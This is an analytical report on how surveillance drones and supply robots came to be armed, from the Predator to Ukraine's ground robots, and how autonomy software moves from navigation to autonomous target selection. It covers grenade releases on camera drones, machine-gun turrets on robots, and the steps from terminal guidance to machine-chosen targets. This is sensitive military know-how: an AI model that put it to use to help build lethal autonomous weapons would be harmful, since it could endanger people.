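The Global Hawk is a large American jet drone that watches wide areas from around 60,000 feet. It can carry about 3,000 pounds of equipment, far more than a Predator, yet the Air Force has never fielded it with weapons. It finds targets for other aircraft, and a short-range missile like the Hellfire would be of little use from that height.

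The K-MAX is a cargo helicopter that Kaman and Lockheed Martin adapted to fly without a pilot. It can lift around 6,000 pounds on a hook. The Marine Corps used it to supply American troops in Afghanistan from December 2011 until 2014 and never armed it. Weapons would have reduced the weight of supplies it could carry, and the Marines already had armed helicopters. According to Smithsonian magazine, engineers had tested uncrewed cargo delivery in the 1960s on the old DASH, a helicopter designed to drop torpedoes. Those tests helped to prove the idea behind the K-MAX.

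By contrast, the ground robot SWORDS shows that a support robot can be armed and even sent to war without becoming an important weapon. SWORDS was a version of the Talon, a tracked bomb-disposal robot, with a machine gun on a remotely controlled mount. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and there is no public record of any of them firing at an enemy. The Army deliberately built the armed version and tested it for safety, so arming the robot was a decision rather than drift.

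### Which ones were armed, and why

| System | Original role | Spare carrying capacity | Weapon available | Approval needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Surveillance | 100 lb per hardpoint before strengthening | Hellfire, in stock | Air Force, Congress, treaty lawyers | Armed in 2001 |
| Firebee | Target, then reconnaissance | 1,000 lb in tests | Maverick | Air Force, with money from Congress | Hit a target in 1971; US never fielded it armed |
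| QH-50 DASH | Attacking submarines | Two torpedoes, by design | Torpedoes, nuclear depth bomb | Part of the original order | Never used its weapons in combat; later spotted gunfire |
| French Reaper | Surveillance | Enough for 500 lb bombs | Laser-guided bombs | French government; US as supplier | Armed in 2019 |
| Italian Reaper | Surveillance | Same aircraft | Missiles and bombs | Italian government; US as supplier | US approved the weapons in 2015 |
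| Dutch Reaper | Surveillance | Same aircraft | Missiles and bombs | Dutch government; US as supplier | Arming announced in 2023 |
| German Heron 1 | Surveillance | Too small for weapons | None | Never reached a vote | Unarmed |
| German Heron TP | Surveillance, with the option of weapons | Enough for missiles | Israeli missiles | Bundestag budget committee | Missiles approved in 2022 |
| Global Hawk | Surveillance | About 3,000 lb, mostly for sensors | None fitted | No arming programme | Unarmed |
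| K-MAX | Cargo | About 6,000 lb | None fitted | No arming programme | Unarmed |
| SWORDS | Bomb disposal, as the Talon | Enough for a machine gun | Machine gun | US Army | Sent to Iraq in 2007; no recorded shots at an enemy |

A drone needs enough carrying capacity to be armed, but capacity alone doesn't determine whether it will be. The Heron 1 had too little, while the K-MAX had more than any armed aircraft in the table needed. Having a suitable weapon doesn't determine it either, since the Firebee had one.

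The clearest difference is whether arming the system would solve a recurring problem for its users. Predator and Reaper crews repeatedly had to wait for someone else to shoot. Firebee crews were no better than pilots at finding targets, and K-MAX crews did not look for targets.

The Predator and the French Reaper also guided other aircraft's weapons before they carried their own. Guiding weapons drew much less political attention than arming the drones did, and it gave crews repeated experience of the delay in relying on other aircraft to strike. A laser designator, or orders to guide other units' fire, would probably give observers earlier warning than the appearance of bombs.

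Approval rules mostly affected when systems were armed. The German committee and French political caution each delayed arming for years, until a change of government or a war. Where a system stayed unarmed for good, it is hard to find a rule that prevented arming, and money and a lack of military interest mattered more.

These patterns come from eleven cases, though, and it is easy to find a factor that fits when the outcomes are already known.

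### Why the table gives no conversion rate

About half of the systems in the table ended up with weapons, but this is weak evidence of how often support systems in general are armed. Most of the systems are in the table because they caused an argument. Parliaments hold hearings about drones that somebody wants to arm, so these drones are better documented than ordinary camera drones.

The share of France's drones that were later armed depends on which drones one counts, and on whether one counts models or aircraft. By mid-2021, according to Perrin and colleagues, France had received 210 tiny DROP drones and 67 NX 70s since 2019, and had ordered 150 ANAFIs. If these are counted with its planned fleet of twelve Reapers, one model in four had been armed, but only about one aircraft in 37. Neither figure is the true rate, since one could reasonably leave out the small drones, which could not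 have carried a Reaper's bombs, and get 100 percent.

The count also depends on when it is made. A count in November 2019 would have included the French Reaper among the unarmed systems, and the Heron TP would have stayed there until 2022. A drone that is unarmed today may be armed later. Many programmes, though, end before anyone has a reason to arm them. Vincent found that American drones remained marginal throughout the Cold War despite repeated efforts to develop them.

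To calculate how often unarmed systems are later armed, researchers would need a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every uncrewed system that several armies bought without weapons in a given year. They would then follow each system until it was armed or retired, and record separately when it first guided another weapon, first carried its own and first fired.

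## How have supply robots and camera drones been armed in Ukraine?

In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have armed camera drones and supply robots in workshops near the front, sometimes within hours. The Predator, by contrast, needed stronger wings, a treaty clearance and most of a year before it could fire a missile. Attack drones in Ukraine made the roads too dangerous for trucks, so armies began using robots to carry supplies, and some units then mounted guns on them.

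### Camera drones, farm drones and racing drones

Early in the full-scale war, Ukrainian troops flew cheap commercial drones for reconnaissance and soon adapted them to carry explosives, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). A common choice was the Mavic, a folding camera drone of about a kilogram from the Chinese company DJI, which opposes military use of its products. Soldiers clip a small, often 3D-printed release under the body and hang a grenade from it. The drone has no spare control channel to trigger the release, so many releases have a light sensor, and the pilot drops the grenade by switching on the drone's lamp. The pilot uses the same camera to find the target and to see where the grenade lands.

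The release adds the "engage" step to a drone that could already find, track and assess. It does not change the airframe or software, and a soldier can unclip it to turn the drone back into an ordinary camera drone.

Large crop-spraying drones carry 30 or 40 litres of liquid, and soldiers replaced the tank with bombs or supplies. Ukrainian companies also built heavy multicopters for the army, such as the Vampire, which lifts about 15 kg. Crews use these aircraft to bomb at night, lay mines and carry food to positions that vehicles cannot reach, and the same aircraft can switch from rations to bombs between sorties. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that heavy drones now bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

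FPV drones came from racing, in which hobbyists flew small quadcopters through goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. Soldiers found that such a drone, costing a few hundred dollars, could carry a rocket-propelled-grenade warhead into a vehicle. FPV drones became ubiquitous in 2023, when artillery ammunition was scarce, according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*. Racing drones had no established support role in either army, so they went from sport to weapon. Factories now build FPV drones as weapons, some with terminal guidance. Ukraine made only a few thousand aerial drones of all kinds in 2022, according to Washington Monthly (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spy unit manufactures ground drones that switch from logistics to lethal* later put the country's capacity at up to 4 million a year.

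### Why supplies moved onto robots

According to Bidochko, trucks used to take supplies to a distribution point in the rear, then pickups carried them on, followed by all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduced the load and created patterns that Russian reconnaissance could spot. By late 2023, drones had made driving near the front extremely dangerous, and Ukrainian units began testing wheeled and tracked robots.

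Russian fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and so cannot be jammed, then extended the danger further behind the front line. Estimates of the depth of this "kill zone" start at 10 km in some sectors. *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Kuzio, 2026) gives an upper figure of 30 miles (about 48 km). Some soldiers have had to walk 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, recalled in Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* that troops used to joke about ground robots because pickups kept overtaking them. Soon after Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, arrived, he said, there would be three or four burned-out pickups in an area while the robot operators kept going.

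The robots are not safe either. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that units avoid moving them in daylight, when FPV crews can easily see them. A DW reporter near Kupiansk watched soldiers hurry to load quadcopters, combat gear, food and fuel onto robots at midnight, with Russian attack drones circling 5 km away. But when a robot is destroyed, no driver is killed with it. Ukrainian crews lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive.

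Protecting supply runs has become another reason to arm robots. Russian drones wait beside the roads to ambush supply vehicles, and Ukrainian units increasingly use robots with machine guns to destroy the drones before the vehicles arrive, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute.

### One chassis, several payloads

Many Ukrainian robots have interchangeable payloads. One is Legit, a tracked robot made by the International Legion of Ukraine's military intelligence. According to Euromaidan Press, it can haul up to 500 kg of supplies with a trailer, carry two grenade launchers with a combat module, or serve as a one-way weapon with an explosive charge. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms* (Kohanets, 2026) quotes Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, as saying that such a robot is no longer a single-purpose solution but "a platform".

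Fitting a machine gun takes fairly little work. According to Ukrainska Pravda, engineers mount the gun in a turret with brackets, and the only mechanical change to the gun is an electric trigger. Motors aim the turret, and on better models software corrects for distance, wind, ammunition and the target's movement. Some turrets also detect people by movement or heat and track them, but an operator decides when to fire. The most common gun is the American Browning M2, mainly because Ukraine's partners keep supplying ammunition for it. Units short of Brownings use lighter guns, including some from damaged armoured vehicles.

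Making an armed robot work in battle is harder. If a round jams, the gun is usually useless until a person reaches it. Driving and firing shake bolts loose, so crews inspect the robot after every mission. A grenade launcher's recoil can destabilize a light chassis, and one unit commander said that no grenade-launcher module on the market could compensate for this while the robot was moving. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test run by the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group.

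Explosives are a simpler way to arm a supply robot. In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying twelve TM-62 anti-tank mines into a building where Russian troops were sheltering, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Twelve of these mines weigh roughly 120 kg, which is less than an ordinary supply load. Robots carry 200 to 300 kg on a typical supply run, according to *Machines instead of people* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A robot that delivers mines for soldiers to unload at a trench can be identical to one whose operator detonates them on board, except that the second needs a way to set them off.

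At least one mine-clearing robot has also been armed. The Zmiy, made by the Ukrainian company RoverTech, costs about $20,000 and can clear 7,000 square metres a day. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, has photographed a version fitted with a Browning gun at a firing range.

### Missions, contracts and deliveries

The best monthly figures come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which counts only supply and evacuation missions. The table combines those in the ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions in place of Ukrainian military* (2026) with the December update in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

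| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,969 | 644 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September and October together | About 59,900, by subtraction | About 980 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |
| **January to November** | **203,019** | **608** |

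The ministry has revised some monthly figures slightly. NV (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports a total of 66,000 missions as of the end of July, but the monthly figures already add up to that many by the end of June.

Units log these missions in Delta, the battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verify them. The units then receive "ePoints" to spend on equipment, including FPV drones and heavy bomber drones, so a unit can acquire weapons by using unarmed robots to deliver supplies. The scheme also encourages units to record every trip, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Most of it is probably real, though, since Bidochko reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

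Ukraine's contracts for ground robots have run well ahead of deliveries. By late July, it had contracted more than 22,000 in 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). The overwhelming majority were logistics robots, followed by engineering and then combat models. The ministry said only that units had received "thousands" of robots, including 2,069 through an online marketplace where units choose their own equipment. The government had planned to contract 25,000 by the end of June, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*, and President Volodymyr Zelensky wants at least 50,000 by the end of the year.

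The number of robots delivered in 2025 is uncertain. Jorge Rivero, a former American bomb-disposal technician writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, puts it at 15,000, up from 2,000 in 2024. But if 22,000 is nearly double the 2025 total, that total was closer to 11,000 or 12,000. Kuzio cites a ministry official who said in March 2025 that Ukraine was set to deploy 15,000. Later writers may have reported this plan as if it had been carried out, or the larger number may include robots bought outside the ministry's contracts.

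Claims about how much of the army's supply work robots do come from particular units and places:

| Unit or area | Robots' share of supply work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd Assault Brigade | 70% | A Ukrainian colonel, in Lowy Institute |
| 3rd Assault Brigade | 80% | Modern War Institute |
| Around Pokrovsk, November 2025 | Up to 90% | BBC, in Atlantic Council |
| 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | Up to 90% | Bidochko |
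| A battalion of the Rubizh brigade | All | Its robot commander, in NV |

These are mostly well-equipped units or very dangerous places, so the army's average is probably lower. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives roughly 80 percent for all Ukrainian front-line logistics, but that may be the 3rd Assault Brigade's figure, generalized.

Much of the robots' work is supply and evacuation. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer said that 47 percent of robot missions delivered supplies or evacuated soldiers. In September 2026 Bidochko reported that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade were logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent were combat. These figures don't prove a trend, because the first covers the army and the second a single brigade. But the brigade has a company that specialises in armed robots, so one would expect its combat share to be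 unusually high.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of assault missions with robots by September 2026. The ministry had counted about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions in that year alone. The count of assaults presumably excludes armed robots that fire from defensive positions, which at least one unit uses almost daily.

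### The crossroads and the bunker

Two operations by NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot company, have received much of the attention. In the first, a Droid TW 12.7 robot with a heavy machine gun guarded a crossroads for 45 days. The Atlantic Council article dates this to late 2025, but Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) dates it to summer 2025. Ukrainian media were covering it by December, which may explain the later date.

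Mykola Zinkevych, the company's commander, said that only the robot was at the position. It replaced the infantry team at the most exposed point, but people still did most of the work around it. An operator controlled it from about 10 km away, while aerial drones watched for Russian movement and relayed targets to him or her. The robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward to the crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening.

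The second operation became famous in April 2026, when Zelensky said that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only uncrewed systems, for the first time in the war. It took place the previous summer in the Kharkiv region. The infantry assault groups waited 5 km from the target, a fortified Russian shelter, according to *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution*. *Inside the Killhouse* (Clerkin, 2026) describes how an attack drone dived into the shelter and exploded, and a ground robot then set off 66 pounds of explosives at the entrance. A second robot drove up. Its operator was about to detonate it when two Russian soldiers pushed a sign through the broken roof saying they were surrendering. A drone led them to Ukrainian lines.

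In *'Robots don't bleed'*, Zinkevych says the unit took the position without firing a shot, though the attack involved explosions. Human judgement was also important, because the operator had to see the sign, understand it and decide not to detonate the second robot.

Experts told The Moscow Times that Zelensky's announcement was mainly a PR move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). Whether the seizure was a first depends on the definition, since the Khartiia brigade had already attacked with only robots and drones near Lyptsi in December 2024. Most of the public detail about NC13's two operations comes from Zinkevych, also called by his call sign, Makar, in the press, and from DevDroid, which sells the robot. Both have reasons to make the operations sound impressive.

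Later attacks may have been much larger. In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed Ukrainian robots had attacked near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The channels counted two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with anti-tank launchers and eight with explosive charges, and said Russian forces had repelled them. If the count is right, Ukrainian units have moved beyond isolated demonstrations, though this attack may have failed.

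### Robots that went back to carrying supplies

Some units have turned armed robots into supply carriers. Khartiia, now a corps of the National Guard, is one of the pioneers of robot assaults. In August 2026 the commander of one of its robot companies, call sign Mathematician, said the company was converting machine-gun robots to carry supplies because it did not have enough robots for logistics. As a result, it had to give up some fire-support missions. NV reported these remarks from a Business Insider interview.

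The commander of a robot unit in the Rubizh brigade, call sign Dozor, said the unit has universal platforms and modules that soldiers can quickly attach or remove, and that converting an assault robot for logistics takes about two hours. Rubizh also converts logistics robots for assault, so a robot's role may depend on what the unit needs on a given night.

The Kastuś Kalinoŭski Regiment, a unit of Belarusian volunteers, seems to have made a more lasting change in how it uses robots. Its commander, Pavel Shurmei, told the Milwaukee Independent (2026) that it first experimented with machine-gun robots but now uses its robots mainly for logistics.

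These units changed course for different reasons. Mathematician still wants armed robots and said that cheaper mass-produced carriers would free robots for assaults. If Ukraine fixes the shortage, the unit may arm its robots again. Shurmei's regiment tried both uses and stayed with supply, which is better evidence that supply is the more useful job. In the same article, Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics said combat robots remain uncommon because armies are still working out how to use them at scale, not because they have failed.

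A rough calculation shows why contracts for 22,000 robots have not ended the shortage. Mathematician said that a robot lasts three or four missions near Kupiansk and perhaps 15 to 20 elsewhere. If every robot lasted 15 to 20 missions, November's 31,769 missions would have used up about 1,600 to 2,100 robots. If every sector were as bad as Kupiansk, they would have used up 8,000 to 10,600. The actual number is probably much closer to the lower range, but even that means replacing a large fleet every few months, so a unit that keeps a gun on a robot gives up a good deal of supply capacity.

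Khartiia has also converted at least one M113, a 1960s armoured personnel carrier, into a remotely controlled vehicle for mine clearance and logistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest mine-clearing vehicle is a 1960s-design APC with nobody inside*. Three units and one old troop carrier are only a few examples, but press coverage has probably missed others.

### Why support remains the stronger use

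Four days after Zelensky's announcement, RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argued that ground robots would have their greatest impact in support roles for the foreseeable future. Its reasons included that robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb, jump and wade like infantry, and that most need a constant link to an operator. Enemy jamming, terrain or weather can break a radio link, while a fibre-optic cable limits the robot's range and can snap.

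More autonomy would reduce the dependence on that link, but driving autonomously across a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complicated, and putting it elsewhere means relying on the vulnerable link again. RAND argues that these problems matter less in supply, evacuation and engineering, where the robots' small size, low cost and low profile outweigh them.

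This is broadly convincing, though supply robots have the same problems. The Lowy Institute quoted one Ukrainian officer as saying that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the kill zone, and a robot that loses its video link can end up in a crater. Bidochko explains that robots do best on repeatable missions with known routes and limited decisions. A supply robot can stop, wait for its connection and still deliver water an hour late, but a robot covering an assault has to see and shoot at the right moment. Starlink, the satellite service many crews rely on, often cannot carry the continuous video that armed robots need.

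Terrain is less of a problem for an armed robot in defence, because it can stay in a dug-in position. Ukrainska Pravda reports that combat robots are most valuable in defence, where they can wait for days and one operator can cover three or four sectors. But infantry are still needed to hold captured ground, and robots cannot clear a trench or building the way an infantry team can.

### Russian robots

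Russia uses ground robots for the same range of jobs. According to Bidochko, researchers have documented at least 32 Russian models and confirmed that at least 20 have been used in combat. The best known are the Kurier and the Depesha. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the Milwaukee Independent that Russian forces use robots for logistics, casualty evacuation and combat, including some that front-line units improvise. He thinks Russia probably has fewer at the front than Ukraine, partly because of poor communications.

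Like Ukraine, Russia is working on robots that carry FPV drones forward and launch them. These robots still transport cargo, but the cargo is used as a weapon.

Russian supply robots have become targets. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts may use different definitions, since a robot hit by a drone is not necessarily destroyed. Neither count shows how many of the robots were armed, and there is no Russian equivalent of Ukraine's monthly mission figures, so it is hard to say whether Russian units arm a larger share of their robots or send armed ones back to supply work.

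### Creep, adaptation or no fixed role

Arming camera drones was wartime adaptation, as was using racing drones as FPV weapons, so calling all of this mission creep would be misleading. The camera drones are the clearest case of a change in role, since DJI sold them for photography and soldiers first used them to observe. But the soldiers who attached grenades knew they were making a weapon, and their armies openly adopted the practice.

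It is doubtful that the Ukrainian ground robots with exchangeable modules had an original support role. The makers of Legit offered cargo, grenade launchers and explosives from the start. A unit that swaps modules in two hours is choosing among uses that the design allows, and a shortage of carriers has pushed Khartiia toward supply.

The arming of these machines has some features of creep. Mathematician told Ukrainska Pravda that experience with combat robots had mainly come from the bottom up, from brigades and corps. A workshop can arm a robot that the ministry bought as a carrier, and the ministry's procurement figures would still list it under logistics. But senior commanders support the experiments and provide resources for them, the ministry buys combat robots as a separate category, and the president has advertised their use. It would be hard to argue that Ukraine's leaders did not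 see that these steps would lead to armed robots.

Creep is more plausible with foreign robots, though much depends on what the supplying country approved, as with the Dutch-funded THeMIS vehicles. The German company ARX Robotics has been delivering hundreds of its GEREON robots to Ukrainian units for logistics and casualty evacuation. If a brigade armed one, it would raise the same question about what the supplying country had approved.

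## How does software for navigation and surveillance come to choose targets?

Ukrainian companies sell much of their drone autonomy as an add-on chip loaded with software, usually smaller than a bar of soap and sometimes paired with a camera. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, firms tend to perfect one function, such as navigation or recognising vehicles, and then adapt it to quadcopters, fixed-wing drones and the gun turrets of ground robots. Most of these functions are also useful in support work, so a drone that selects its own targets may contain very little code specific to weapons. The functions build on one another, and each one transfers a different decision from a person to the software.

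### Flying without satellites

Jamming satellite signals prevents a drone from reliably determining its position, whether it carries medicine or a warhead. One remedy is visual odometry, in which software tracks features on the ground from one video frame to the next to calculate how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up over a long flight, so some drones also compare the camera's view with stored satellite images to correct their position.

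The American company Skydio uses a form of visual odometry in its X10D reconnaissance drone. At first the method worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked up too few usable features from higher up. Skydio has since extended it to 300 metres.

Nearly all of a surveillance drone's navigation software can be reused in a strike drone. The developer mainly has to add a route that ends at a target. Ukraine's long-range attack drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences, and they match the terrain below against stored images when jamming is heavy. People still choose the destination. The Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Its final approach is also mainly manual, and one operator described working from a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. A long flight without satellite signals is therefore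 poor evidence that software chose the target.

Navigation software can also contribute to a strike when it runs only on a surveillance drone. In 2024, Ukrainian forces flew an American V-BAT drone 95 km into contested territory, using software that estimates the drone's position without GPS. The drone found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike.

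### Detecting and tracking objects

An object detector is a neural network trained on labelled images. For each video frame it produces boxes, each with a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Someone sets a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes that score above it. A tracker then links the boxes around the same truck from frame to frame, so the program can treat them as one moving object.

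Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones, which used it to film athletes, and later adapted it for military use. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, where soldiers mostly use them for reconnaissance and to help other units find targets.

Surveillance footage can be reused too. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, later the defence ministry's Avengers team, collected and labelled video from roadside cameras to train models to follow Russian columns. Those models became less useful when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely on the roads. The team turned to drone video, which shows objects from different angles and at different sizes, and built a large labelled dataset. A drone manufacturer can now request footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, and train its recognition software inside the ministry's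 protected system. Video that a unit recorded to update a map may therefore help train software for an attack drone, even though the drone that recorded it is unchanged.

To use a detector on a weapon, engineers need a computer small and cheap enough to run it in flight. This is partly why they often train small models for particular jobs. CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat. If the software only draws boxes around objects, a person still decides which object matters and whether to attack it.

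### Terminal guidance on a chosen target

FPV pilots often lose control of their drones shortly before impact. Portable jammers protect valuable vehicles out to 200 or 300 metres, hills block the radio signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that typically only 10 to 15 percent of missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed.

Terminal guidance lets the pilot choose the target from outside the jammer's range. A terminal guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs around $50 to $100. To use it on a truck, the pilot finds the truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the module takes over. One algorithm follows the truck while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

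The tracker does much the same job here as when a drone films a cyclist. The main addition is a link from the tracker to the flight controls that steers the drone into the object instead of keeping it at a distance. A person has chosen the target and the moment of attack, so under US policy this is still a semi-autonomous weapon. On another common system, the VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections after locking on while the radio works. If the radio fails, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian steps into view.

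CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a unit may need one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine. These estimates are uncertain because the paper relies heavily on interviews with soldiers and companies that sell such systems. But even half that improvement would explain why units want the modules.

### Selection by the machine

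A developer can turn terminal guidance into machine selection by replacing the pilot's switch with a rule, such as attacking the highest-scoring tank inside a given area. The navigation, detector, tracker and guidance can all stay the same. The person then decides where and when to send the drone and which classes of object it may attack, but not which individual object it hits.

ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, already has most of the components needed to choose targets. It detects objects automatically and locks on from about 1 km away. Through ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, a user can upload a mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone without any communication. The classes ZIR recognises include tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles can help it avoid attacking them, but only if someone writes a rule to exclude them.

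The Fourth Law has a five-step plan for reaching full autonomy. The first step is terminal guidance, followed by automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The company has stated this goal openly, so its progress would be hard to call mission creep. But an army that buys the first step as an aid for its pilots might still drift into full autonomy if the later steps arrive as updates to a product it already uses.

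Ukraine is moving towards buying such systems in quantity. In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1 tested drones from seven companies against moving ground targets, and recommended six of the companies' systems for procurement. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the drones as able to detect and strike such targets autonomously. That wording could cover both drones that wait for an operator's approval before striking and drones that do not.

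### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian airfields with FPV drones that its agents had brought close to the bases in trucks. Many early reports credited artificial intelligence, but the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, which claims hits on 41 aircraft, describes a combination of AI algorithms and manual control. It reports that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached the target. It does not mention software choosing which aircraft to hit.

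Just Security later wrote that the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, although operators selected the final target groups. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also cited reports that the Ukrainians had used old Russian planes in a museum as training data.

In *We have the technology!*, Winberg found very little support in the videos for the claim about AI targeting, and traced the claim to a social media account that gave no source. The videos show the screen of ArduPilot's mission planner. The drones flew a planned route, in some cases for more than six kilometres, then hovered until a pilot took over through the Russian mobile phone network. The pilot picked an aircraft and landed the drone on a weak spot. Janes also judged that operators probably took manual control near the targets.

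Winberg suggests the confusion may have arisen because planners could have given each drone a final coordinate where they expected a bomber to be parked. A drone without a link would then land there and explode, which on video would look much like a machine recognising a bomber. On the available evidence, Spiderweb combined hobby navigation software with more than 100 human pilots, and it is weak evidence of machines choosing targets.

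### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia gas station

Russia's V2U is a propeller-driven attack drone with a 2.9 kg warhead. Its first known use by Russian forces in Ukraine was in February 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The recovered parts are easier to verify than this claim. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold stored terrain images, a downward-facing laser sensor and a Jetson Orin, a small computer module from the American company Nvidia.

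The V2U's parts, including its Jetson Orin computer, could run a target detector, but they don't prove that the drone uses one to select targets. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that spots for Ukrainian forces, also carries a Jetson Orin. A pilot can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile data connection, which uses a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He said the drones recognised one another by colours painted on their wings. If software chose those targets, it may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because both armies use such vehicles. *How Russia Is Building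 a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that such behaviour "suggests" a move toward full autonomy. That inference is reasonable, but an observer on the ground cannot easily tell whether a drone is controlled by onboard software or by a pilot on a mobile link.

The evidence is better for a different Russian drone, a Molniya that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* investigated the attack with Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Meduza (2026) reports that this drone and others like it had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, which makes a remote pilot very unlikely. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that researchers read unencrypted data from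 a computing module and found terrain images and code showing which categories of object the system could recognise and attack.

In this account, Russian operators chose the gas station, and the software, which had learned to recognise propane tanks, chose the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, so a navigation error probably caused the deaths, however well the drone recognised targets. The investigators were mostly on the Ukrainian side, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was a Jetson Orin.

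### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The account comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center. According to dev.ua's summary, *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew a programmed 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which software searched for targets without help.

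The drones had no video link, so nobody watched the attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones inspected the area later, and the team concluded that the attacks had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The area was heavily contested, so something else could have caused at least some of this damage. Without video, nobody can count the things the software attacked by mistake, which makes it hard to judge how well it worked.

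Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. Some writers call the ten drones a swarm, but the account of the test fits ten drones searching separately equally well. The story is plausible because the technical steps were already available in 2024, but its only source is a person who makes drones for a living.

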